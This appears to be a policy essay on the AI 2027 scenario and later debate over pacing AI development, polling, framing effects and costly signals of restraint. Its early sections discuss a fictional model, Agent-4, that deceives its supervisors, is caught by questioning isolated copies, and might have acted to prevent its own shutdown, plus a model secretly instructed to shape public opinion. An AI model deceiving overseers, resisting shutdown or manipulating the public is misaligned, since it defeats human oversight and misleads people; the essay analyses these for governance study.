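The most important assumption is that Agent-4 really is deceptive. The committee doesn't know this when it votes, but the reader does. A complete set of endings would also include the cases where the alarm was false:

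| Decision | Agent-4 is deceptive | Agent-4 is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nearly everyone dies | Not written: OpenBrain keeps its lead and loses nothing |
| Slow down | OpenBrain builds a safer model | Not written: OpenBrain gives up its lead over a false alarm |

The story leaves out the case in which the AI isn't deceptive, but that omission doesn't make it wise to continue. When the possible loss is extinction, even a modest chance of deception can justify a slowdown that would probably prevent it. Still, the committee has to weigh both cases, and the reader can't judge from the story how likely each one is.

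The slowdown also succeeds very quickly. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, making its team of experts five times as large. They isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, and their contradictions provide proof against Agent-4 within weeks. By January the company has found a training method that works. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a note that OpenBrain might very plausibly never have caught Agent-4.

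Even the cautious ending includes a gamble. In April 2028, OpenBrain's researchers can't be sure that Safer-4 is safe, because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument for trusting it. Some researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain continues. This resembles the choice that leads to extinction in the other ending, except that OpenBrain has better evidence this time and the model turns out to be safe. The cautious ending is therefore weaker evidence for slowing down than it first appears, because its good outcome also depends on a later decision to hurry.

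OpenBrain can slow down only because the government protects its lead. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to effectively close the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks later slow Chinese progress by 40%. Without these measures, the committee's decision to slow down might have let an equally deceptive Chinese model take the lead.

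In *AI 202X*, an alternative scenario on the forum LessWrong, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might make an American victory after a slowdown highly unlikely. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and an invasion would cut production of the chips that America uses to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. The other possibilities include a slowdown by both countries, an end to the race, and a world in which one country builds a weak but safe AI and the other a powerful and dangerous one.

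The committee dismisses a treaty too easily. In October, its members hear that an agreement with China is extreme and unlikely. In the race ending, China offers "unprecedented concessions" for an agreement in November, but the Americans refuse because they are winning. In the other ending, China also wants a mutual slowdown, but neither government wants to be seen as giving in. The story's own facts therefore don't require the committee to choose only between continuing and slowing down alone.

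The story also leaves out most of the ordinary harm from waiting. In both endings, the public gets superhuman AI around the middle of 2028, so the slowdown delays almost nothing for users. The losses it does show are months of lead and the businesses of the five American companies. The story includes no patients who die while waiting for a treatment, a harm that Bostrom's model counts.

The story's two-month lead makes a slowdown look more dangerous than estimates for today's released models would, since most of those estimates put the lead at four months or more. But a short lead in the story's 2027 could mean a very large difference in ability, depending on how fast the follower was also moving. At full strength, Agent-4 could make research on better methods 70 times as fast, so two months of its work would equal nearly 12 years of research by people without AI.

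### What the authors have said since

In the introduction on its *AI 2027* website, the AI Futures Project says that its goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a note there, it also denies mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

That description fits the race ending better than the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then went back to the vote and looked for the most likely way people could stay in control. The AI Futures Project says the second ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. Readers who compare the two endings are therefore comparing a forecast with the best path to a good outcome that the writers could find.

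In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that voting to slow down is the better choice. They add that they don't endorse many of the decisions that follow that vote and would recommend something quite different.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes some of the assumptions in the group's earlier scenario. It gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. With rivals that close, OpenBrain could lose its lead to another American company before losing it to China, and a government worried only about China might be more willing to let it wait. The new scenario also departs from the earlier story in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. One objection to that story was that a model clever enough to deceive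 the whole company might have foreseen the committee's decision and acted to prevent it.

### From predictions to plans

In July 2026, the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for what should happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that it is not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI, and each checks that the other complies. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely.

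News reports describe this plan differently. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls it a delay of superintelligence to 2040, Semafor calls it a temporary pause in frontier research, and 80,000 Hours calls it a slowdown that would feel faster than any period in human history, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. All three descriptions are defensible, but "pause" suggests that life will stay much the same, which is nearly the opposite of the plan's forecast.

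Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August with four ways that the government could do this without waiting for China:

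- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their frontier models, including internal ones. They could, for example, have to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- **Computing quotas.** Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. They would publish the safety research so that they had little reason to hide other work in it.
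- **Older models for research.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk limit.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month.

None of these would delay release. Under the first two, companies would have more computing power for customers than before, and under the third, the public would probably get to use a model before the company's own researchers. Their main drawback is that they would slow the developers' research, which *AI 2027* treats as the one thing nobody can risk slowing.

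The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best of the four options if a government can run it well, because companies could then move quickly when they had good evidence of safety. It admits that a risk of 1% a month is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

The total risk under a monthly limit also depends on how long the transition lasts. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months and 60% after 30. A slower transition would need a stricter monthly limit to keep the total the same. In the group's own example, which Gan borrowed for his model, the accepted total is about 40%.

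The group also acknowledges that fixed quotas gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, when that time is least useful. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues for slowing down mainly in the range of capabilities where work to reduce risk does the most good, and for adjusting the limits as evidence arrives.

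The plan also assumes that China would need much longer to catch up than it did in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. With a year instead of two months, the committee in *AI 2027* could have investigated Agent-4 without risking the whole lead if it didn't get a quick answer.

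It is less clear whether the government has the power to do any of this. The AI Futures Project writes that the government could already require pacing, though some measures might need Congress. A reader replied on the project's blog that no American law explicitly mentions limits on computing power, training runs or capabilities. The reader added that the Supreme Court had recently read the president's emergency economic powers narrowly, and that nobody had ever used the Defense Production Act to slow a technology. In *AI 2027*, the act works because the companies that lose their projects agree not to sue.

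### The scenarios compared

| Question | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* | *How to pace the US frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody acts? | OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 | Superintelligence arrives in the next few years | Companies advance at full speed |
| Which options are on the list? | Continue with fixes, or slow down alone | A verified deal between the US and China | A pause, quotas, older models for research, or a risk limit |
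| Who decides? | A committee of company leaders and officials | The two governments | The US government, with outside auditors |
| How far behind is the rival? | Two months | Less important, because both countries slow down | Four to eight months; about a year to catch up if the US halts |
| What does the delay achieve? | Proof of deception, then a safer model | About a decade to solve alignment and spread power | Lower risk while the US stays ahead |
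| Who bears the cost? | OpenBrain, and five American rivals | Everyone who would have gained from earlier superintelligence | Developers, mostly through slower research |

In all three scenarios, the people who would use or be affected by the AI have no vote. *AI 2027* at least includes their anger, which helps bring about the vote to slow down. It also has the government release a version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI, and presents this as part of the good ending.

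*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares AI to nuclear weapons and predicts that a country that tries to dominate the technology will provoke sabotage by its rivals. A large lead would then make a country a target, rather than keep it safe as in *AI 2027*, so moving more slowly could be safer even for a government that cares only about its own power.

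In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that has long warned about superintelligence, described four futures: an international halt, an American national project to build superintelligence first, light regulation of private companies, and mutual threats of sabotage. MIRI favours the halt. A six-week delay by one company would barely matter in any of the four, which shows how much the options that seem worth discussing depend on whose decision is being considered.

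Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, rejects a pause but not every kind of delay. In March 2026, he called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in *Threading the Needle*. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he discusses why a coordinated slowdown might still work. In a May 2026 essay, he predicts that access to frontier AI will soon be scarce and selective. If he is right, limited release will become the default, and developers will have to justify general release.

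The Institute for Progress is more cautious about the whole discussion. It supports some preparation but calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and says nobody should decide lightly to slow AI progress. Its criticism of the term is fair when applied to the four American options, since a company that says it supports pacing might accept a rule about older models but fight a ban on training.

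### Role-played exercises

In a written scenario, one team decides what every character does, whereas in a role-played exercise, different people play the characters and may refuse the choice the designers expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran such exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, and say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss AI.

The best-documented series of games is probably Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several years of imagined AI progress. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games that they and other facilitators ran over four years. Races between teams often made the imagined world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe usually required cooperation between countries.

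The analysis relies on the facilitators' experience, and people tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones. A stricter record would include, for every turn, which options the players considered, what they chose and how far behind they believed their rivals were. Even then, the estimates would be rough. For example, if players raced in 30 of the 43 games, the true rate for similar players could be from about 56% to 84%.

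That rate would still describe players in a game, who know that the session will end in a few hours, that nobody will lose a job or a war, and that the designers probably included a catastrophe for a reason. Some may race because it's more fun, and others may cooperate because they think that is the lesson. Real executives face stronger pressure to continue, but they also have more to lose.

Exercises could be more useful for studying how an option's description affects the choice. Organizers could run the same crisis with two sets of instructions, one in which the model stays in use unless the players vote to stop it, and one in which it stays off unless they vote to turn it back on. If similar teams chose differently under the two sets, the default would be a likely reason.

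### What a scenario can test

Lawfare describes *AI 2040* as an example of "scenario scrutiny", in which policy writers test a proposal by working out in detail how it might unfold. This is a good way to find missing steps. A plan to slow down and keep the lead, for instance, has to specify where the extra computing power comes from, which law allows the government to take it, and what happens if the chips stop arriving. Critics of *AI 2027* and of the pacing plan found problems of this kind.

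A story can be coherent whether it is likely or very unlikely. The slowdown ending needs at least six things to go right: researchers notice the deception, the committee listens, the isolated copies contradict one another, the other companies give up their projects, a more transparent model keeps up with DeepCent, and the new training method works. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is about 12%, compared with about 53% if each step has a 90% chance.

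A low figure would not mean that a slowdown usually fails, because other routes could also lead to a good outcome. The vivid detail of the race ending doesn't make extinction more likely either. Each extra detail makes that exact story less probable, though it may make the danger easier to imagine. To estimate the chance of either outcome, a forecaster would have to add up the probabilities of many possible stories, including ones too ordinary to be published.

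### One decision written twice

The committee's choice in *AI 2027* can sound quite different without any change to the facts. An executive who wanted to continue might put it like this:

OpenBrain, which is two months ahead of DeepCent, can delay its research while staff investigate Agent-4, or continue limited use of it inside the company with extra safety training and closer monitoring.

A member of the safety team might write:

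Agent-4 shows signs of deceiving its supervisors. OpenBrain can continue to expose the company's research, security systems and next model to it, or take it out of use until a safety check is complete.

Each version leaves out facts that would help the other side:

| Fact in the story | Delay or limited use | Exposure or safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 shows several signs of deception | Left out | Stated |
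| Each sign could have an innocent explanation | Left out | Left out |
| Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity | Hidden by the word "limited" | Stated |
| A weaker model does much of the monitoring | Hidden by "closer monitoring" | Left out |
| DeepCent is two months behind | Stated | Left out |
| Nobody knows how long an investigation would take | Left out | Hidden by "until a safety check is complete" |
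| Older models could continue some of the research | Hidden by "delay its research" | Left out |

The word "limited" is accurate only in that customers have no access to Agent-4. Inside OpenBrain, hundreds of thousands of copies work with few practical limits. "Safety check" is equally misleading because it implies a routine procedure with a known end. In the story, OpenBrain loses its entire lead because of the investigation and the weaker replacement model.

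The two versions also start from different baselines. In the executive's version, research is moving forward and the committee would be taking something away, so supporters of a delay must justify it. In the safety team's version, the company is already in danger, so supporters of continued use must explain why it should stay there. Experiments could measure how much such differences change people's answers.

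A fairer version of the scenario would describe the evidence of deception and its weaknesses, what Agent-4 controls, and the size and uncertainty of the lead. It would also specify a date for reviewing the decision and what finding would change it.

Both versions of the choice leave out the option that does the most good in "AI 2027". After the vote to slow down, but before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain cuts the link between its copies and lets them continue their assigned tasks under closer watch, while researchers question frozen copies separately. This restricted use produces the evidence that finally justifies the shutdown. A committee that saw only the two options might never have considered restricted use.

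## Framing, public opinion and perceived legitimacy

People accept a decision because of who made it, how they made it, or what it achieved. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people accept that a decision was properly made by someone entitled to make it, and it depends mainly on the first two. These grounds can conflict. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a customer could think the company had the right to withhold its own product but object that nobody outside could check its reasons. Another customer who was glad that the model never came out could still think that no company should make such decisions alone.

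Delays are especially hard to justify on the third ground, results. If a delay prevents an accident, the public sees nothing happen, just as it would after a false alarm. The developer therefore has to rely on its authority and its procedure. Framing, meaning the choice of wording, baseline and listed options, can change how people judge all three.

### The disease problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths:

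| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The two certain options are the same, and so are the two gambles, but changing the wording moved the result by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people tend to avoid risks when thinking about gains and take them when thinking about losses.

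Framing could affect opinions of a limited release in the same way. If 600 hospitals want a new model and the developer gives it to 200 of them, the developer could say "200 hospitals will get the model now", which compares the decision with withholding the model, or "400 hospitals will have to wait", which compares it with a general release. The disease problem suggests that the second wording would make people more willing to gamble on releasing the model to everyone, but nobody seems to have tested this.

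Real arguments about AI rarely differ only in wording. Mentioning a race with China, for instance, adds a fact or a claim that may be relevant. Most experiments on AI policy therefore measure the effect of extra arguments or different options. A change in people's answers doesn't show that they were irrational.

### Experiments on descriptions of AI policy

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes an early survey experiment on arms-race language, conducted in June 2018 with 2,000 American adults. All of them read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short article that either called for heavy investment to stay ahead or warned that the race could cause a catastrophic war.

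Only one article clearly changed opinions. It warned about war, quoted Elon Musk, and led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. A similar warning that quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people had no such effect, so the speaker or the exact appeal may have mattered more than the danger of war. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the race framing, because even the people who read no article had just read about a race.

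The options in a question can have a larger effect than the arguments. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 1,007 likely voters considered a ban that would make building more powerful AI systems "illegal for the time being", until research proved that they would be safe. The wording of the ban was the same in both questions:

| Choice offered, 10–11 June 2026 | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
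|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban or regulatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 percentage points when the alternative was guardrails rather than no regulation. Someone who prefers guardrails to the ban, and the ban to no regulation, could consistently choose the ban in one question and guardrails in the other. If the same people answered both questions, as the published results suggest, at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. A delay could likewise be popular when the only alternative is immediate general release, but unpopular when limited release is also an option.

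Voters were also choosing between a ban and guardrails that were assumed to work. The guardrails option would require companies to prevent their models from helping to create bioweapons and from evading human control, which the incidents of 2026 suggest they can't yet guarantee. The institute, which generally favours regulation, recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join.

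The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Support was lowest for national security tests by government experts and highest for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Because the questions differed in policy as well as wording, the range doesn't measure the effect of framing alone.

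*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them, while those about jobs and children had the most. People may still accept extinction risk as a reason for delay without wanting to campaign about it. But a developer that explains a delay by warning of catastrophe may get less public support than one that describes a concrete harm.

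The evidence on lost benefits is less direct. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed Americans from a sample of 2,142 either positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. A similar message about medical benefits might reduce support for a delay, though perhaps by less, because a delay only postpones the benefits.

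No published experiment seems to compare "pause" with "pacing" as names for the same policy. The names may well matter, since "pause" implies that something stops and "pacing" that it continues. But polls that use different names usually describe different policies too, so comparing their results can't show whether the name affects opinion.

### Polls on slowing AI

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

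These figures are much higher than the 49% who chose "too fast" in a 2023 survey described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, but opinion may have changed less than it first appears. In the 2023 survey, 19% of people were uncertain, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Leaving out the uncertain people raises the 2023 figure to 60%.

People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want a delay. In July and August 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) asked 1,509 adults whether they supported or opposed an idea that some experts had proposed, "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". Of those surveyed, 67% supported the pause and 16% opposed it.

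That wording probably raised support for the pause. It attributes the idea to experts, describes it as temporary, and mentions neither China nor any lost benefit. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) estimated that 51% would support a temporary pause on some types of AI development and 25% would oppose one. The samples, years and types of AI differ, so the gap between 51% and 67% isn't evidence of a trend.

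More information doesn't always reduce support for slowing down. In another 2023 poll, by the AI Policy Institute, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. When the question gave more detail, 72% still wanted to slow down, but 15% wanted to speed up.

Questions that ask people to agree with a statement produce the highest figures. In the institute's June 2026 poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which inflates such results. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) corrects for this by asking people to rate one statement supporting regulation that slows AI and another opposing it, then reversing the second score before averaging the two.

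Public support for an AI lead over China depends on what the lead is weighed against. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 22–28 June, 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. When Change Research asked people to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026).

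The AI Policy Institute instead asked respondents to choose between keeping AI from America's enemies while maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and giving developers the freedom to innovate. The first option was preferred by 71% and the second by 17%. Many voters therefore seem to care about America's lead but not to accept it as a reason for leaving companies alone.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but people generally wanted to slow development rather than stop it. The United States can do both only if its developers are far enough ahead or China slows down too.

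### Companies or governments

The largest experiment on who should make the rules for AI is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices between proposals.

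People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Whether a government or a company developed the rules mattered only about a quarter as much. These averages include many pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so people must have chosen safety over innovation about 61% of the time when the two were paired. They chose a government's proposal over a company's only about 53% of the time.

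That small preference for government varied with question order and country. People answered three sets of questions, on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. Their preference for government was three to four points stronger in the later sets, which implies hardly any preference in the first. People in Brazil slightly preferred companies, while those in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments.

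The AI Policy Institute found a much wider gap, with 62% choosing government-led standards and 24% company-led ones. But under the company-led option, companies would also evaluate themselves, while under the other the government would evaluate them. Many people may have been rejecting self-assessment rather than company-led standards.

Other polls support that interpretation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) found that 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to decide if a model is safe. More people chose the government (30%) than Anthropic (14%), but neither had majority support because 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion.

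Trust in companies is also low. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. A developer that announces a delay therefore has to convince people who mostly don't trust it.

### An experiment that compares delay with limited release

None of these surveys includes a choice between delaying a model and releasing it to selected users, and no published study seems to include one. The proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey concern the aims of regulation. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey concerns building models, so responses to it are little evidence of what people would want done with a finished model.

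A direct experiment would describe one finished model with a suspected flaw, the same rival and a six-week decision. Each person would read about one of four choices, assigned at random:

- The developer releases the model to all paying users with safeguards.
- The developer releases it to selected users and monitors them.
- The developer delays release but uses the model internally.
- The developer delays both release and internal use until more tests are complete.

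The experiment would also vary whether the company, a government agency or an independent board made the decision, and whether outsiders had checked the evidence. Participants would then say whether the decision was right and, separately, whether the decision-maker was entitled to make it. Asking both would identify people who support the decision but reject the authority of whoever made it.

The experiment would need about 1,570 people for each choice, or roughly 6,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two of the choices. Testing whether the effect of a choice depends on who makes it would take many more people.

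A follow-up could tell half the people that the flaw was real and the other half that it was a false alarm. If learning of the false alarm made people deny that the company had the right to wait, the company's perceived legitimacy would depend on luck as well as procedure. Another group could see all four choices together, which would show how much support a delay loses when limited release is also an option.

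### How large a lead is enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts that Americans will ever feel far enough ahead of China to slow down. People in Washington told her that tighter export controls would make them more comfortable with pacing AI development, but none could say how large a lead the United States needed. Qian calls this more a psychological problem than a capability problem.

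She blames what she calls the "but China" bundle, six beliefs about China's advantages. Three concern the inputs to AI: talent, electricity and data. The other three concern what happens after a model exists: commercial products, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy. Each can make China seem to be winning even when its best models are months behind.

Qian concludes that neither electricity nor talent would matter much during a temporary slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Qian also cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Despite some famous departures, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

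Opinion polls support part of her argument. In Pew's polling, three times as many Americans say China is more advanced in AI as say the United States is, although many are unsure. In GovAI's 2018 survey, 52% rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% for America's. If people already believe that China is ahead, a measured American lead of seven or nine months may not reassure them.

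In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder, even if no race is under way. Similarly, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

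*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives a possible example of race language influencing policy. China's draft rules for generative AI would have required universal licensing, but the final rules of July 2023 dropped this requirement, and some scholars attribute the change to the pressure of a security race. However, China kept its security assessments and political content rules, and a wish for economic growth could also explain the change.

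The opposing view is that every month of a lead in AI matters. Anthropic argues that democracies have to lead because authoritarian states could otherwise shape the rules for AI and use it to automate repression. It says the main task is not to squander the American advantage.

The two views can be reconciled, because a month of lead can be valuable and still be worth using for safety work. In Amodei's plan, the purpose of a lead is to give developers time for that work, so a lead they never use for it is wasted. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, increasing a lead beyond a certain size adds no further safety.

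Protecting every month of a lead makes more sense when the lead prevents harm. If a hostile government is about to get a model that can attack power grids, each month of lead gives defenders another month for repairs. Losing a month may also matter more than it appears to if AI-run research lets the leader widen its lead. But these are reasons to be careful about limiting development, much more than about delaying release.

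One way to test Qian's claim would be for the government to commit to a number before it is needed:

required lead = length of the halt × rival's relative speed + reserve

If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-month halt in capability research with a three-month reserve (both figures are invented) would require the United States to have a nine-month lead, which is ChinaTalk's estimate for unreleased models. If they slowed to half speed because they had fewer American models to learn from, a six-month lead would be enough. If officials reached their announced number and then asked for more, that would be strong evidence for Qian's view.

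So far, her evidence consists of conversations and a pattern of policies, which can't show that no lead would ever be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the size of the American lead as an open research question and notes that if the lead is small, a pause will have to include China. A joint slowdown is another option because it doesn't require a large lead, but it does require a way to detect cheating.

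### Reactions to the delays of 2026

Public reactions show which arguments people use, but not how common those arguments are. People who write letters or speak to reporters care more than most, and editors tend to choose the strongest statements.

The July letter from more than 1,200 employees of AI developers, *Pacing the Frontier*, carries unusual authority because its signatories know the technology and, in many cases, would lose money if development slowed. But they asked only for the means to slow AI later, not for an immediate delay. Their request suggests that they didn't expect their employers to be able to slow down alone. The number of signatures can't show what most employees think, because it leaves out both those who disagreed and those who were afraid to sign.

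Critics have accused Anthropic of using safety to protect itself from competitors. In October 2025, well before the delays, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company gets rules written for its own benefit. Suspicion of AI companies' motives is widespread. In Verasight's July 2026 poll, 43% said AI companies designed their proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% said they did so mainly to protect the public.

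Parts of Amodei's plan would help Anthropic commercially. NDTV Profit reports that he wants tighter export controls on chips and action against unauthorized distillation, both of which would hold back Chinese competitors. He also wants limited exemptions from antitrust law so that companies can coordinate on safety. Competitors sometimes use such coordination to agree on higher prices or keep newcomers out.

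His proposed waiting period is harder to explain this way, because a leading company would have to wait more often than one catching up. A company seeking protection would also have little reason to stop its own training before any law required it. Still, a company can sincerely support a policy that is also profitable for it. Anthropic's motives are not evidence of whether the policy reduces risk or whether a less profitable version would work as well, and the policy has to be judged on both.

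Sacks also objects to giving a regulator power to block models. According to *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026), he told Fox Business, "If you try to have an FDA for AI," referring to the drug regulator, "we could lose this AI race to China." About a month earlier, a White House economic adviser had told the same network that the administration was considering a similar testing regime. American voters seem less worried. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, which drew a comparison with drug approval, 68% preferred a formal review before wide release and 20% preferred light-touch oversight.

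Sacks's objection is strongest if approval is slow and China keeps advancing. A drug trial can take years, whereas a delay of a few months can erase most of the lead over China in AI. But the objection applies mainly to a regulator that blocks training or research, as Amodei's proposal would allow, and much less to one that blocks only general release.

After the Axios report in November, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to International Business Times UK. Schatz wants Congress to use its authority. Greg Casar's call to hear from the employees is about procedure, because the public can't judge a decision without hearing the evidence behind it.

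Others, including former White House adviser Neera Tanden, argued that companies should not release technology they can't control, though the companies were already following that rule. But focusing only on release overlooks the staff and agents already using the model.

### When people believe that a developer is holding back

Developers can announce restraint at almost no cost, so outsiders look for signs that it is genuine. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply the idea of a costly signal to AI. A signal is costly if its sender would pay a price for bluffing or breaking its word. They distinguish four kinds, and the events of 2026 offer a possible example of each:

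| Kind of signal | How it works | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Anthropic's former promise to delay dangerous development |
| Sunk costs | A price paid at once that the sender can't recover | The training that OpenAI discarded with GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Instalment costs | A price that the sender keeps paying | Anthropic's 14-day wait after each frontier model |
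| Reducible costs | A price paid now that later benefits may offset | OpenAI's monitoring, if it also attracts cautious customers |

"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper that Helen Toner co-wrote while on OpenAI's board, used Anthropic's delay of the first Claude as an example of costly restraint and compared it favourably with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. The contrast was reasonable, but only Anthropic knew how much it had expected to earn from an earlier launch.

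Delaying a model is evidence that a developer is careful only if a careless developer would be less likely to do it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful. A careful developer would delay a doubtful model 80% of the time, and a careless one would do so 40% of the time, perhaps for the good publicity. Seeing a delay should then raise the observer's estimate to 67%. If delays were so expensive that a careless developer delayed only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 89%.

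This is why it matters who bears the cost of a delay and whether anyone can see it. Anthropic's pretraining delay may have been expensive, but the public saw a rising share price and no lost product. Commitments that restrict a company lose credibility once the company has dropped them, as Anthropic did in February.

A delay is also easier to believe if the developer says in advance what will end it. Anthropic's pretraining delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied, which only Anthropic can judge. According to NDTV Profit, the checkpoints Amodei suggests would instead require evidence of specific safety properties. Outsiders could check such a rule only if the developer published the test, the passing score, the date of the next review and the name of whoever decides.

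Fixed conditions for release can be too rigid, since testers may discover a danger that the original test didn't cover. The developer should then be able to extend the delay, but should have to publish the new reason. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the delay is due to a safety problem, a late product or a marketing decision.

Outside reviewers can establish whether a developer told the truth, but their checks don't give the people affected any influence. Hospitals that would lose access, volunteers who would have to repair newly found flaws, and workers whose jobs might change know things that a safety team doesn't. A developer could publish the main options before deciding and respond to these groups' objections, even if it couldn't reveal the details of a dangerous flaw. This would take time, so it suits a planned waiting period better than an emergency.

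### Who is entitled to decide

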